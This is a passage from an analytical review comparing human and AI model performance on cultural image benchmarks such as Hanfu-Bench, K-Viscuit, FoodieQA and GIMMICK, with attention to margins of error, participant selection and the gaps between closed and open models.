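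Zhou and colleagues do not break the human scores down by feature, so it is unclear whether the experts' advantage over Doubao came from dating robes, telling a *bijia* from a *banbi*, or something else. A breakdown would be very rough anyway, because each feature has only 20 questions and a score of 70% on 20 questions has a margin of error of about 20 points.

### Margins of error

The 160 questions are a sample of all the hanfu questions the researchers could have asked, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. If a test-taker gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of the score is

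√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% on 160 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 160), or 3.6 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about twice that on either side, so Doubao's single-image score of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 63% to 77%.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score because both contain error. Two test-takers with scores in this range need to be about 10 points apart before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation for the gap. This figure is conservative because everyone answered the same questions. If the same questions were hard for everyone, much of that error cancels out, but calculating how much would require each test-taker's answers to each question.

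Combining the two kinds of question gives 320 in total and reduces the margin of error on a difference between scores to 7–8 points. Across all 320, non-experts averaged 61.3% and experts 80.5%.

| | Both kinds of question | Difference from non-experts | Difference from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-vision | 72.2% | +11.0 | −8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | +5.2 | −14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.2% | −13.0 | −32.3 |
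| InternVL2.5 | 43.5% | −17.7 | −37.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 40.0% | −21.3 | −40.5 |

Most of these gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The open models scored clearly below both groups, and GPT-4o scored clearly below the experts. Doubao's lead over the non-experts is also too large to explain this way, but its deficit to the experts only just is. The choice of questions could explain GPT-4o's lead over the non-experts, so only GPT-4o can fairly be called "comparable" to them. If Doubao did leave 15 questions unanswered and they count as wrong, its lead over the non-experts shrinks to 7.5 points and also becomes doubtful.

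On single-image questions alone, the open models score between 5 and 10 points below the non-experts, a gap within the margin of error. The claim that open models do worse than people who know nothing about hanfu therefore depends on the multi-image questions.

The choice of people is a much bigger source of uncertainty. Suppose the three experts scored 70%, 77.5% and 85%, invented scores that average to the reported 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the average of all similar experts would then extend about 19 points either way. The true spread could be narrower or wider, but Zhou and colleagues give only the group averages.

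Even the 19-point gap between experts and non-experts is weak statistical evidence about people in general. Six people can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so if familiarity with hanfu made no difference, the three experts would still rank highest by chance one time in 20. A ranking of these six people cannot give stronger evidence than that, however well the experts do. People who know hanfu almost certainly do better on questions about it, but the size of their advantage is uncertain, and so is how much a model would have to improve to match a typical hobbyist, let alone a dress historian.

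Some public leaderboards already account well for error in model scores. *Chinese Classical Bench*, a leaderboard for models working with classical Chinese, prints a 95% range beside every average and puts models whose ranges overlap into one tier, with the advice to "treat within-tier order as noise". Two Claude models, at 0.662 and 0.613, share its top tier. A Hanfu-Bench table in that style would put the three open models in one tier on single images.

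### One picture or several

Non-experts scored 6.7 points higher and experts 6.0 points higher when they had several pictures to choose from, even though guessing is less likely to succeed in that format. In interviews afterwards, participants said they looked for differences between the pictures and reasoned from those. They found this most useful when the four outfits were fairly similar, because a single difference then stood out.

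The multi-image format also requires less vocabulary. To answer a single-image question about sleeves, a viewer has to know what four names mean, or enough of them to eliminate the rest. A typical multi-image question contains one name, such as "*pipa* sleeve", and a viewer who knows roughly what a *pipa* looks like can search the four pictures for that shape. Odd-one-out questions contain no names.

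Zhou and colleagues contrast this human gain sharply with the models' results, as all five models scored lower on the multi-image questions in the full sets. The contrast is weaker on the balanced questions, which are the ones people answered. Only MiniCPM and InternVL scored lower with several pictures on those, by 25 and 14 points. Qwen and GPT-4o scored the same in both formats, and Doubao scored 4.5 points higher with several pictures, a gain similar to the human one if Doubao's score is sound. The closed models probably dropped on the full sets partly because the single-image set was so easy.

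A lack of hanfu knowledge cannot be the main reason MiniCPM and InternVL did worse with four pictures than with one. MiniCPM correctly judged whether an outfit was for a man or a woman 90% of the time from one picture, but picked the right picture out of four only 59% of the time. InternVL's accuracy fell from 94% to 73%. Both models could evidently tell men's outfits from women's. A model given four pictures has to process them as one long sequence of tokens and keep track of which details belong to which picture, and small models with less training on such input often mix them up. GPT-4o and Doubao scored 94% or more on gender in both formats.

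The World Heritage benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has a similar pair of tasks, naming a site and picking its photograph. People scored 8 points higher on picking, though with 50 questions per task the difference could be chance. The five models that attempted both tasks averaged 89% on naming and 84% on picking. One of them, GLM-4.6V-Flash, did slightly better on picking, so here too, not every model did worse on that task.

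### Learning during the test

Participants also told the researchers that they learned about hanfu styles as they went along and used earlier questions to work out later ones. They could do this without being told the right answers. For example, if a question asks which picture shows a *mamian qun* and three of the four outfits have trousers, a non-expert can find the skirt by elimination and learn what a *mamian qun* looks like. A later question that shows one picture of such a skirt and offers four names is then easy to answer.

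The models had no such opportunity, since the instructions that Zhou and colleagues print contain one question each and nothing from earlier questions. A person answering question 150, by contrast, had already practised on 149 others.

Hanfu-Bench concludes that the models are limited in their ability to learn from context, but its experiment does not test this because the models received no context to learn from. A fairer version would put the earlier questions and pictures in the prompt, or give each person only a few questions. The practice effect also complicates the comparison between formats. The paper does not report the order of the questions, and if participants did the single-image ones first, some of their improvement on the multi-image ones came from practice rather than from having more pictures.

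The size of this effect on the human baselines is hard to guess, but it probably raised the non-experts' scores more than the experts', because the experts had less to learn. If so, an untrained person answering one question with no preparation would score below 57.9%, and the models would compare better with that person.

### Prompts, language and backgrounds

The wording of the instructions affected scores more when the models saw a single image than when they saw several. The five wordings differed slightly in how they described the model's expertise. The one that called the model an expert on traditional clothing "and its modern adaptations" noticeably lowered scores, mainly on the question of an outfit's type. Mentioning modern adaptations probably made the models more likely to see them.

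Asking a model to reason step by step or justify its answer produced no clear improvement. The step-by-step prompt required the model to describe features such as the collar and closure, then rule out options one at a time, much as a hobbyist would. This method helps only if the model identifies the features correctly and knows which period they belong to. Many models released since reason at length before they answer, so the result may not apply to them.

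With English instructions, all five models did worse on single-image questions, but MiniCPM and Doubao did slightly better on multi-image ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the single-image options are full of specialist terms that translate badly, while a multi-image question has such a term only in its wording. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation less well. Their models also did worse in English, but the biggest drop, 6.1 points on a measure close to accuracy, was on picking the photograph of a named site. The site's name is the only term to translate in that question, but a model that does not recognise the English version has no other clue, so a single term can evidently be enough to cause errors when the answer depends on it.

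Leaving the background in the pictures improved accuracy most for type and gender. A modern street or shop interior, for example, may hint that an outfit is a modern adaptation. For some other features, the background made certain models less accurate, probably because it added details unrelated to a sleeve or a collar. The main results use pictures without backgrounds, so they better test what a model knows about clothes but slightly underestimate how well it would do on ordinary photographs.

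### The age of the scores

Zhou and colleagues released Hanfu-Bench on 2 June 2025 and revised it on 28 September 2025. Its scores therefore describe models available by 2025, and nobody appears to have published scores for later ones. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Beyond Words Alone* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) tested 17 model configurations on translating Chinese social media posts that depend on slang, pictures or both. The 17 include GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several versions of Qwen3.5, but none of the five from Hanfu-Bench. Qwen3-VL-8B, the successor to the Qwen model in Hanfu-Bench, came last when the models could see the pictures, translating 51% of the posts adequately, against 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

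Translating slang is a different task from dating a robe, so these figures do not predict scores on hanfu. Some evidence suggests that a newer model of the same size would not do much better. On the heritage questions of Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 81.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 80.2%, and on naming the dynasty they scored 64.4% and 63.1%. The largest closed models have changed far more since GPT-4o. Doubao scored only about 8 points below the three experts in 2025, and the best models of 2026 have probably closed most or all of that gap, but they have not yet been tested on these questions.

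## Locals, foreigners, students and specialists in other studies

Hanfu-Bench compared people with different levels of knowledge about one subject. Most other studies that test people on culture-specific images choose participants by where they come from, and many test only one group. Across these studies, only some participants could search the web, and some had helped write the benchmark.

### Koreans and Americans on the same questions

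*Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest comparison of insiders and outsiders. Its question set, K-Viscuit, has 657 four-option questions about 237 pictures of Korean food, games, clothes, buildings and other subjects. Each picture has one question about the name of the thing shown and up to four that require other knowledge about it. For the human test, the researchers drew 25 pictures at random, in proportion to the size of each of the ten categories, and used one question of each kind per picture.

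The insiders, 20 Korean graduate students in their mid to late twenties, averaged 80.2% on these 50 questions. The 14 outsiders, who came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, averaged 47.0%. All of them turned out to be American. They earned $5 and had 20 minutes, an average of 24 seconds per question.

The scores had a standard deviation of 2.69 among the Koreans and 5.95 among the Americans. Park and colleagues do not specify whether these figures are percentage points or numbers of questions. Even if they are numbers of questions, which would make the spread twice as wide in percentage points, the 33-point gap is about ten times its standard error, so the luck of recruiting these 34 people cannot explain it.

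It is less clear whom the Americans represent. The researchers wanted people who knew fairly little about Korean culture, but five of the 14 rated themselves very familiar with it, seven somewhat familiar and two slightly familiar. If those ratings are accurate, a typical American would score below 47%. But people doing paid online tasks have some reason to overrate their familiarity and to rush, and rushing would have lowered their scores.

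Vocabulary also explains part of the gap. The questions are in English, but many Korean terms are spelled out in Latin letters. One sample question shows a building and asks the viewer to choose between four parts of a traditional house: *sarangchae* (men's quarters), *anchae* (women's quarters), *sadang* (ancestral shrine) and *daecheongmaru* (wooden-floored hall). An American could recognise the shrine without knowing the word *sadang*. At least one question also requires American knowledge, as the viewer has to recognise Cheomseongdae, an ancient observatory, and match its function to that of the Griffith Observatory in Los Angeles.

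Park and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo performed about as well as the Koreans. They take this as a sign that using a model to generate varied cultural questions works better than relying on individual people. This doesn't follow, because GPT-4-Turbo drafted the questions itself and native speakers then selected the good ones. Its 80.8% on the full set partly measures how often it gives the same answer twice. GPT-4o, from the same company, reached 89.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 81.6%, while the weakest open model, at 48.3%, did about as well as the Americans. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

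### Locals who are not specialists

*FoodieQA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Chinese people on Chinese food. Volunteers uploaded meal photographs that existed only on their own phones and cameras, and the researchers kept 389. Eight co-authors, all native speakers from Sichuan, Guangdong, Shandong and other parts of China, annotated the dishes and checked the questions. Five were doctoral students and three were postdoctoral researchers. For each question, two people who had not written it answered from their own knowledge.

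The checkers scored 91.7% on 403 questions that show four dishes and ask about things like flavour, price or amount. On 256 questions about a single dish, half of which ask for its region or cuisine, they scored 74.4%. On 705 questions that name a dish without showing it, they scored 56.2%. They could also flag a question as bad, and the researchers discarded 310 questions this way. The checkers would probably have got some of these wrong, so their scores may be slightly high.

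The drop from 91.7% to 56.2% has a simple cause. China has many regional cuisines, the benchmark covers 14 of them, and nobody grew up with them all. When a dish lay outside their experience, the annotators wrote "I don't know" and guessed. Li and colleagues report separate scores for the questions that did not require this:

| | All questions | Questions within the annotators' knowledge | The rest (calculated) |
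|---|---|---|---|
| Single dish, shown | 74.4% (256) | 81.8% (168) | 60% (88) |
| Dish named, not shown | 56.2% (705) | 85.7% (307) | 33% (398) |

The 33% is not far above the 25% expected by chance, so both annotators were probably guessing on most of the unfamiliar text questions. The 60% is higher than the average of about 53% for one person who knows the dish and one who guesses at random, so people can evidently work out something from how an unfamiliar dish looks.

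A cook from Sichuan is an insider to Sichuan food but nearly an outsider to Shandong food. Qwen2-7B, a small open language model, scored higher than the eight researchers on the text questions across 14 cuisines, but this does not show that it knows any one cuisine better than a person who grew up eating it.

FoodieQA also has an outsider baseline, but it is a single person with no special knowledge of Chinese food, who answered a random sample of 100 questions in English. This person scored 77.2% on questions comparing four dishes and 46.5% on questions about a single dish. The single-dish score is almost the same as the Americans' 47.0% on K-Viscuit, which also offered four options. GPT-4o, given the questions in Chinese and using the best of four prompts, scored 86.4% on comparisons and 72.7% on single dishes. It was about 5 points behind the insiders on comparisons and about level with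 them on single dishes.

Zhang and colleagues also tested co-authors on their questions about World Heritage sites in China. The three, all college students and native speakers, answered 350 five-option questions without a search engine, 50 on each of seven topics. In one place the paper describes them as knowledgeable about cultural heritage, and in another as "not heritage experts". The survey instructions estimated 15 minutes, which would leave less than three seconds per question, so either the survey came in parts or the estimate was wrong. If the students hurried, their scores are too low.

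The human participants averaged 67.3%, against 81.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the six models tested, all of which were open. People did worst at dating buildings, with 44.7%, and all three gave the same answer to only 16% of those questions. That is only slightly more than the roughly 10% expected if each had independently got 45% right and spread their wrong answers evenly. Some questions were easier to guess because they included implausible options. One printed example lists "The era of EU integration" among the possible dates of a Chinese building complex.

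Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising sites but weak on history. The three students showed the same pattern. Their score and Qwen3-VL-8B's were both 31 points lower for dating a site than for naming it. Dating is harder for anyone without training in architectural history.

### Locals as each other's answer key

Awal and colleagues measured human performance on CulturalVQA using the answers they had collected from local people, without recruiting separate test-takers. For each of the 1,455 questions with at least three answers, they removed one person's answer and had the model judge compare it with the others. They repeated this for every answer and averaged the results. All 66 annotators were born in the country concerned or had lived there for at least 18 years.

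Such a score measures agreement among locals. Suppose the judge accepts any answer that matches another person's. If two of three locals write the same word, the judge accepts their answers and rejects the third, so the question scores 67%. If five locals split three to two, every answer matches another and the question scores 100%, although the locals disagree. The judge's errors also lower the score, as do correct answers phrased in unusual ways.

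Locals scored between about 55% and 85%, depending on the country. Iranians scored above 80%, but only four people wrote the Iranian answers. The lowest scores were 56% for Rwanda and 62% for Nigeria, where locals sometimes gave different answers to the same question. When Nigerians were asked for the local name of an object that people in a picture are beating, they answered *ìlù*, *igba* and "drums". The first is Yoruba and the second is Igbo, so people from two cultures in one country gave different correct answers. Three people named three different places when asked where in Rwanda a crop mostly grows.

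The human scores varied little by subject, from 71% on rituals to 75% on drinks. GPT-4o averaged 61.4% across the countries and scored below the locals in every one, by about 2 points in Brazil, less than 7 in Canada and the United States, and more than 13 in Iran, Nigeria, India, Turkey and Ethiopia. The scoring slightly disadvantaged the humans, because each human answer had one fewer reference answer to match than a model's answer did.

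Across the 11 countries, the correlation with human scores was 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.69 for Gemini, but only 0.1 to 0.4 for the open models. The closed models therefore tended to do worse where locals agreed less. Their low score for Rwanda is probably due partly to questions without a settled answer, which more knowledge of Rwanda wouldn't help them answer. This can't explain GPT-4o's 57% for Iran, where locals agreed with one another.

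Awal and colleagues did not test any outsiders. They ran three controls with GPT-4 instead:

- the question alone, without the picture
- the question and the name of the country
- the question and the names of things that Google Lens, an image search tool, recognised in the picture

The name of the country helped GPT-4, and labels from Google Lens helped it more, but it did far better when it could see the picture. So answering the questions takes more than the name of an object in the picture. The exception is Brazil, where GPT-4 did very well with the Lens labels and GPT-4o nearly matched the locals, probably because many of the questions need only a rough idea of what is in the picture.

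These controls show what a language model trained on a large amount of text can do with little or no access to the picture. They are a poor substitute for an outsider, who can see the picture but has read much less about what it shows. The study has no score for a tourist with a phone, who would be the most realistic outsider today.

### Local viewers with a search engine

*MINERVA-CULTURAL* (Singh, Nagrani and colleagues, 2026) uses videos instead of pictures. It has 2,400 questions about 540 videos from 18 places, including Egypt, Mexico, Japan and Tamil-speaking India, each in a local language. The videos last from one minute to over an hour and show subjects such as local sports, festivals and cooking. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the free-text answers on a three-point scale.

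The human baseline is the most careful in this section. New local evaluators, who had not seen the answers, watched the video and could search the web for unfamiliar things but could not use a language model. They scored 95.2% overall, and between 90.5% and 98.2% in each of the 18 places. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 45.1%, followed by GPT-5 with 42.2%. Gemini's scores ranged from 28% on Telugu questions to 64% on Korean ones.

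A judge from the same family as the leading model might favour it slightly, which could affect its 3-point lead over GPT-5 but could not produce a 50-point gap between people and models.

The way Singh and colleagues prepared the questions also explains part of that gap. In a trial phase, they trained local writers to make questions hard for language models, and rejected questions that a model could solve from one frame, from the sound alone or from general knowledge. Other local experts then answered questions without seeing the key, and the researchers discarded any on which the writers and these experts could not agree. As in CulturalBench, the first step lowers models' scores and the second keeps local people's scores high.

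The baseline does help rule out harder or more ambiguous questions as the explanation for the differences between languages. If the Telugu questions were harder than the Korean ones, Telugu speakers should do worse than Koreans, but they scored 93.2% and the Koreans 92.4%. Across the 18 places, the correlation between the human scores and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is about −0.1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o on CulturalVQA. The human scores vary so little that the exact figure for Gemini means little. But Gemini's difficulties with Telugu and Tamil videos are due to the model, whereas GPT-4o's difficulties with Rwanda were partly due to the questions.

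### Volunteers faced with 77 cultures

For some questions nobody is an insider, because the pictures deliberately mix cultures. In *Culture in a Frame*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called C3B from comics, about a thousand of which they generated with an image model. One shows a Brazilian footballer in a Scottish kilt arguing with Chinese table-tennis players in Beijing. Test-takers choose the cultures in the background and the correct list of culturally typical objects, decide whether there is a cultural conflict, and write down which objects conflict with which culture.

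Three student volunteers answered 100 questions at each of three difficulty levels, which depend on how many cultures the picture contains. The main text calls them graduate students and the appendix calls them undergraduates. They had up to an hour per question, but needed only 27 seconds on average at the easy level and 61 at the hard one. The table gives their scores, with the average of 11 open models in brackets:

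| | Easy (1 culture) | Medium (2–3) | Hard (4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background cultures | 92% (48%) | 78% (33%) | 69% (26%) |
| List of typical objects | 77% (29%) | 60% (27%) | 51% (26%) |
| Is there a conflict? | 100% (51%) | 100% (54%) | 100% (42%) |
| Describe the conflicts | 60% (2%) | 45% (2%) | 35% (1%) |

The perfect scores on conflict are less impressive than they look, because anyone who understands the definition gets full marks. Song and colleagues define a conflict as two distinct cultures in one picture, so the answer is always "no" at the easy level and always "yes" at the other two. The definition is also odd for a test of culture, since a kilt in Australia counts as a mistake under the answer key.

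An average over 11 models also exaggerates how far the models trail people, because it includes models that didn't follow the instructions. LLaVA-NeXT often described the picture instead of choosing an answer, and LLaVA-1.5 chose "A" for most of the object lists. The best model on those lists, Llama 3.2, scored 59% on the full set, where pictures contain 2.3 cultures on average. The volunteers scored nearly the same, 60%, at the medium level, although the two scores come from different sets of questions. On the background cultures, the best model scored 54% and people were well ahead.

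The volunteers' scores show how well attentive students do with general knowledge and plenty of time, not how well insiders or specialists would do. This is a reasonable reference for a benchmark that covers 77 cultures.

### An expert when the crowd sets the answer key

*The New Yorker* regularly prints a cartoon without a caption. Thousands of readers submit captions, and other readers rate them. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) uses this contest to train and test models on four tasks. In matching, the test-taker picks the caption that belongs to a cartoon from five options. In one example, a giant amoeba sits in an airline seat, and the right caption is a complaint that it should have bought two seats. In ranking, the test-taker picks which of two captions readers preferred. There are also two harder versions of ranking. One pairs a caption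 from the readers' top ten with one ranked around 1,000th, and the other pairs a caption ranked in the thirties with one ranked just after 300th.

An expert caption writer got every matching and ranking question right. On the two harder tasks, the writer agreed with the crowd 60% and 40% of the time. Guessing between two options would give 50%.

The correct answer in the matching task does not depend on taste, because only one of the five captions belongs to the cartoon. The captionist's perfect score there shows skill at reading the pictures. The answer key for the ranking tasks records what many readers found funny, so a captionist who prefers the caption in 300th place to the one in 30th has only misjudged what most readers would prefer. Both captions are competent, and a professional may value a fresh idea that most readers don't enjoy as much.

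The low scores have at least two possible explanations. Captionists may share a standard that differs from the public's, or such captions may not differ consistently in quality, so that anybody's choice is close to random. One person's answers cannot distinguish between these explanations. If several captionists judged the same pairs, agreement among them would favour the first and disagreement the second. With only a few questions, a low score would not even show that the captionist did worse than chance. If there were 20 questions, someone flipping a coin would get 8 or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

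The model has an advantage at this kind of task because it is trained directly to match the answer key. Vural and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for choosing the crowd's favourite caption. Their best model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 76.1% on ordinary ranking, more than the non-experts and every other model they tested. If such a model overtook the captionist on the harder pairs, it would be better at predicting readers' taste but not necessarily at judging cartoons.

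The same question applies to less subjective benchmarks. The answer key in Hanfu-Bench reflects what hanfu enthusiasts agree on, and the one in CulturalVQA consists of answers written by a few locals. An "expert" score shows how closely a specialist agrees with the people who wrote the key. If those people know less than the specialist, a low score may reflect the specialist's greater knowledge.

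### Exam-takers

VMMU, a benchmark of Vietnamese exam questions that include pictures, compares models with students who took the exams. Models that reason at length before answering score higher than the average student but lower than the best.

The result is weak evidence about cultural knowledge because most of the questions, such as geometry problems in Vietnamese, do not depend on culture. Unlike in the other studies, however, the students had prepared for the material, and the comparison includes the top of their range as well as the average. This matters because a model that beats the average of three or eight insiders may still be far behind the most knowledgeable one.

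### Where the results agree and where they clash

On questions that show one picture and ask for a fact about it, insiders outscored outsiders by 33 points on K-Viscuit and 28 on FoodieQA, although the FoodieQA figure is based on one outsider. The FoodieQA gap shrank to 15 points when questions asked people to compare four dishes. On Hanfu-Bench, experts outscored non-experts by about 20 points on both single-image and multi-image questions.

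Across the studies, belonging to a culture also did not give people much knowledge of its history or of other regions. The Korean students had the most trouble with history, the Chinese students with dating buildings, and the Chinese researchers with food from provinces other than their own.

Two 2026 studies got opposite results on whether models have caught up with people from the culture concerned. A small open model beat three native speakers by 14 points on the World Heritage questions, but local people beat the best closed model by 50 points on the video questions. Neither study selected its participants as specialists, so the type of person explains little of the difference.

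The age of the models does not explain the difference either. Zhang and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both tested models from the Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL families. These scored about 80% and 82% on the heritage questions but 13% and 22% on the videos. Some of that drop is due to the change from five answer options to free answers, but people scored higher on the videos (95%) than on the heritage questions (67%).

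The design of the questions is the most likely cause. An encyclopedia contains the answer to nearly every heritage question, and models have been trained on far more encyclopedia articles than a college student has read. The students also could not search for answers. The video questions ask about what happens in one particular clip, so memorised facts help less, and the viewers could look up anything unfamiliar. Singh and colleagues also selected questions that were hard for models and on which local people agreed. Zhang and colleagues did not deliberately do either.

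The effect of each factor is easier to see within a single study, where the others stay roughly constant. Replacing Koreans with Americans on K-Viscuit changed the human score by 33 points. The type of question mattered at least as much. The FoodieQA annotators scored 36 points lower on named dishes than on comparisons of four pictures, and the heritage students scored 39 points lower on dating a building than on finding the right photograph. The choice of model can also reverse the comparison with humans. On K-Viscuit, Claude 3 Opus scored 70.0%, about 10 points below the Koreans, while GPT-4o, released about two months later, scored 89.5%, about 9 points above them.

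The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than any in the table below, so the models' scores reflect what models could do when each study ran.

| Study | People | Questions they answered | Rules | Human score | Model score in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues (K-Viscuit) | 20 Korean graduate students | 50, four options | Same questions as the Americans | 80.2% | GPT-4o: 89.5% on all 657 questions |
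| Park and colleagues (K-Viscuit) | 14 Americans recruited online | 50, four options | 20 minutes, $5 | 47.0% | As above |
| Awal and colleagues (CulturalVQA) | 66 locals from 11 countries | 1,455, free text | A model judge compared each answer with those of other locals | About 55–85%, by country | GPT-4o: 61.4% on all 2,378 questions |
| Li and colleagues (FoodieQA) | 8 Chinese co-authors, 2 per question | 403 with four pictures, 256 with one, 705 with text only | No search; guess if unsure | 91.7%, 74.4%, 56.2% | GPT-4o: 86.4% with four pictures, 72.7% with one |
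| Li and colleagues (FoodieQA) | 1 person without special knowledge of Chinese food | Random sample of 100 | Questions in English | 77.2% with four pictures, 46.5% with one | GPT-4o in English: 80.6%, 68.0% |
| Song and colleagues (C3B) | 3 student volunteers | 100 at each of three levels | Up to an hour per question | Background cultures: 92%, 78%, 69% | Average of 11 open models: 48%, 33%, 26% |
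| Zhang and colleagues (ChinaHeritaQA) | 3 Chinese college students, all co-authors | 350, five options | No search | 67.3% | Qwen3-VL-8B: 81.5% on the full set |
| Singh and colleagues (MINERVA-Cultural) | New local evaluators in 18 places | Free-text questions about videos, from a set of 2,400 | Web search allowed, language models banned | 95.2% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45.1% |
| Vural and colleagues (cartoon captions) | 1 expert captionist | Four tasks with two or five captions to choose from | The crowd's preference is the key for ranking | 100% on matching and ranking; 60% and 40% on harder pairs | Best model: 76.1% on ranking |
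| VMMU | Vietnamese exam-takers | Exam questions with pictures, mostly not cultural | Exam | Average student below the reasoning models, best student above | Reasoning models between the two |

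## Closed and open models across cultural benchmarks

Many cultural benchmarks have no human scores but cover more models than most studies that tested people. They help explain why closed models scored much higher than open ones on Hanfu-Bench and CulturalVQA. The open models tested on those two benchmarks were mostly small, so the gap may come from model size, model age, or something the makers do differently, such as collecting better training data.

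*GIMMICK*, by Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, tested 31 models, five of them closed, on 728 living traditions from 144 countries. The traditions came from UNESCO's records of intangible cultural heritage and include Congolese rumba, a Japanese silk-making technique and the courts that settle irrigation disputes around Valencia. In the main test, 20 vision-language models gave free-form answers to 2,233 questions about photographs. GPT-4o drafted the questions from UNESCO's descriptions, and annotators from six world regions checked them. An answer counted as correct only if it began with the expected answer. GPT-4o also graded every answer from 0 to 100, with 50 for a partly correct one.

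| Models | Number | Correct, all regions | Correct, Western Europe and North America | Correct, sub-Saharan Africa | Judge's score, all regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 5 | 19.0% | 25.0% | 12.6% | 46.8 |
| Open, 72–78 billion parameters | 2 | 16.0% | 24.0% | 9.3% | 34.1 |
| Open, 26–38 billion | 2 | 13.8% | 21.9% | 7.7% | 31.0 |
| Open, 7–11 billion | 6 | 8.0% | 13.4% | 3.9% | 25.3 |
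| Open, up to 4 billion | 5 | 6.5% | 11.1% | 3.7% | 19.5 |

The 15 open models averaged 9.3%, about half the closed average. But 11 of the 15 have 11 billion parameters or fewer, and the closed models' lead shrinks from 9.7 points to 3.0 if only the two largest open models are included. Scores also rose with size within the InternVL2.5 family, from 4.0% with 1 billion parameters to 10.3% with 8 billion and 16.8% with 78 billion.

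GPT-4o scored 25.4%, still 8.7 points ahead of the best open model, and is probably much larger. Schneider and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between size and accuracy, but they had to assume that the closed models have 1 trillion parameters, or 500 billion for two cheaper ones. The InternVL comparison does not rely on assumed sizes.

How much of the gap disappears also depends on the scoring. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0% under the strict rule, below InternVL2.5-78B, but 46.1 from the judge, against InternVL's 33.6, probably because Claude often put the right word in the middle of a sentence. With the judge's scores, the closed models' lead is 21.5 points over all open models and 12.7 over the two largest. There is little sign that GPT-4o, as the judge, favoured answers phrased like its own, since its lead over Gemini Pro was 3.9 points under the strict rule and only 1.7 under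 its own judging.

### Regional gaps

In Schneider and colleagues' results, the two largest open models have the largest regional gap, scoring 14.7 points lower on sub-Saharan questions than on Western ones. The closed models' gap is 12.4 points. From Western to sub-Saharan questions, scores fall by half for the closed models, by 61% for the two largest open models, and by two thirds for the smallest open models. The smallest models have the narrowest gap in points only because their scores are low in every region.

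Differences in subject could explain part of the gap between Western and African questions, but most of it remains when the ten most common subjects are given equal weight. Rituals make up about 20% of the African questions on those subjects and 8% of the Western ones, and closed models get 8% of ritual questions right, compared with 30% of food questions. With equal weights, closed models score 19% on Western questions and 9% on African ones, and the largest open models score 22% and 8%.

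Without local test-takers, it is hard to rule out that the African questions are harder for everyone. Singh and colleagues could rule this out in their video study because local people scored about equally well everywhere.

Telling the models which country a picture came from helped most on questions about Africa. The closed models' scores rose from 12.6% to 21.2% on African questions and from 25.0% to 30.3% on Western ones. The models had evidently learned more about African traditions than their first answers showed, but often failed to recognize where the picture came from. Most of the difference between models also disappeared when the question was less specific. When choosing a tradition's country from four options, the closed models and the open ones with at least 26 billion parameters all scored around 90% or more.

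### Reading Korean and knowing Korean history

*KRETA* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a much wider gap using 2,577 multiple-choice questions about Korean images that contain text, such as signs, menus, posters and exam sheets. The four closed models led the 14 open ones by a reported average of 24.2 points, although the paper's scores give 23.0. The largest of these open models has 14 billion parameters, so none is comparable in size to the big open models in GIMMICK.

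The weakest closed model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 73.3%, only slightly above two open models, the Korean VARCO-VISION (72.3%) and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL (71.8%). On the 1,426 questions that mainly require reading, Qwen2.5-VL scored 94.2%, about the same as the closed models' average of 94.0%. On the other 1,151 questions, which require reasoning or outside knowledge, it scored 43.9%, while the closed models averaged 64.7%.

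The widest published gap between closed and open models is uncertain because Hwang and colleagues report it inconsistently. In one passage they put it at 40.7 points, in Korean history, but in another they give that figure for reasoning questions in arts and humanities and 37.8 points for history. In the table of scores by subject, closed models average 72% in history and open models 34%, a gap of 38 points.

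History has only 60 questions, and the closed models differ greatly from one another. GPT-4o got 56 right, Gemini 2.0 Flash 47, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42 and GPT-4o-mini 27. The best open model, an InternVL2.5 with 4 billion parameters, got 28. GPT-4o is therefore far ahead of the small models, but being closed does not by itself give a model knowledge of Korean history. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash helped write most of the benchmark, but not these questions, which come from official exam papers. Past papers and their answers may well have been in the models' training data, though.

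Larger models did not always score higher in this study. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 68.5%, 3.3 points below the 3-billion-parameter version. Hwang and colleagues suggest that extra multilingual training data diluted the larger model's knowledge of Korean. But the two models differed mainly on the 478 science exam questions, where the larger one scored 15.1% and the smaller one 33.9%. Both scored about 80% on the other questions. A score of 15% is worse than random guessing, so the larger model probably failed to give many of its answers in the required form.

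### The year of release

Studies often compare new closed models with old open ones. *EuraGovExam* (2026), a benchmark of civil service exam questions presented as images, reports that the best open model, Qwen2-VL-72B from 2024, scored 44.7%, while the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.0%. GPT-4o, a closed model also from 2024, scored 42.0%. The exams don't test culture, but these results show how a difference of a year or so in release dates can look like a difference between closed and open models.

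The translation study by Li and colleagues includes open models of similar size from different generations. Qwen3-VL-32B, from 2025, translated 62.6% of the Chinese social media posts adequately when it could see the pictures. Qwen3.5-27B, from February 2026, has fewer parameters but translated 73.9% adequately.

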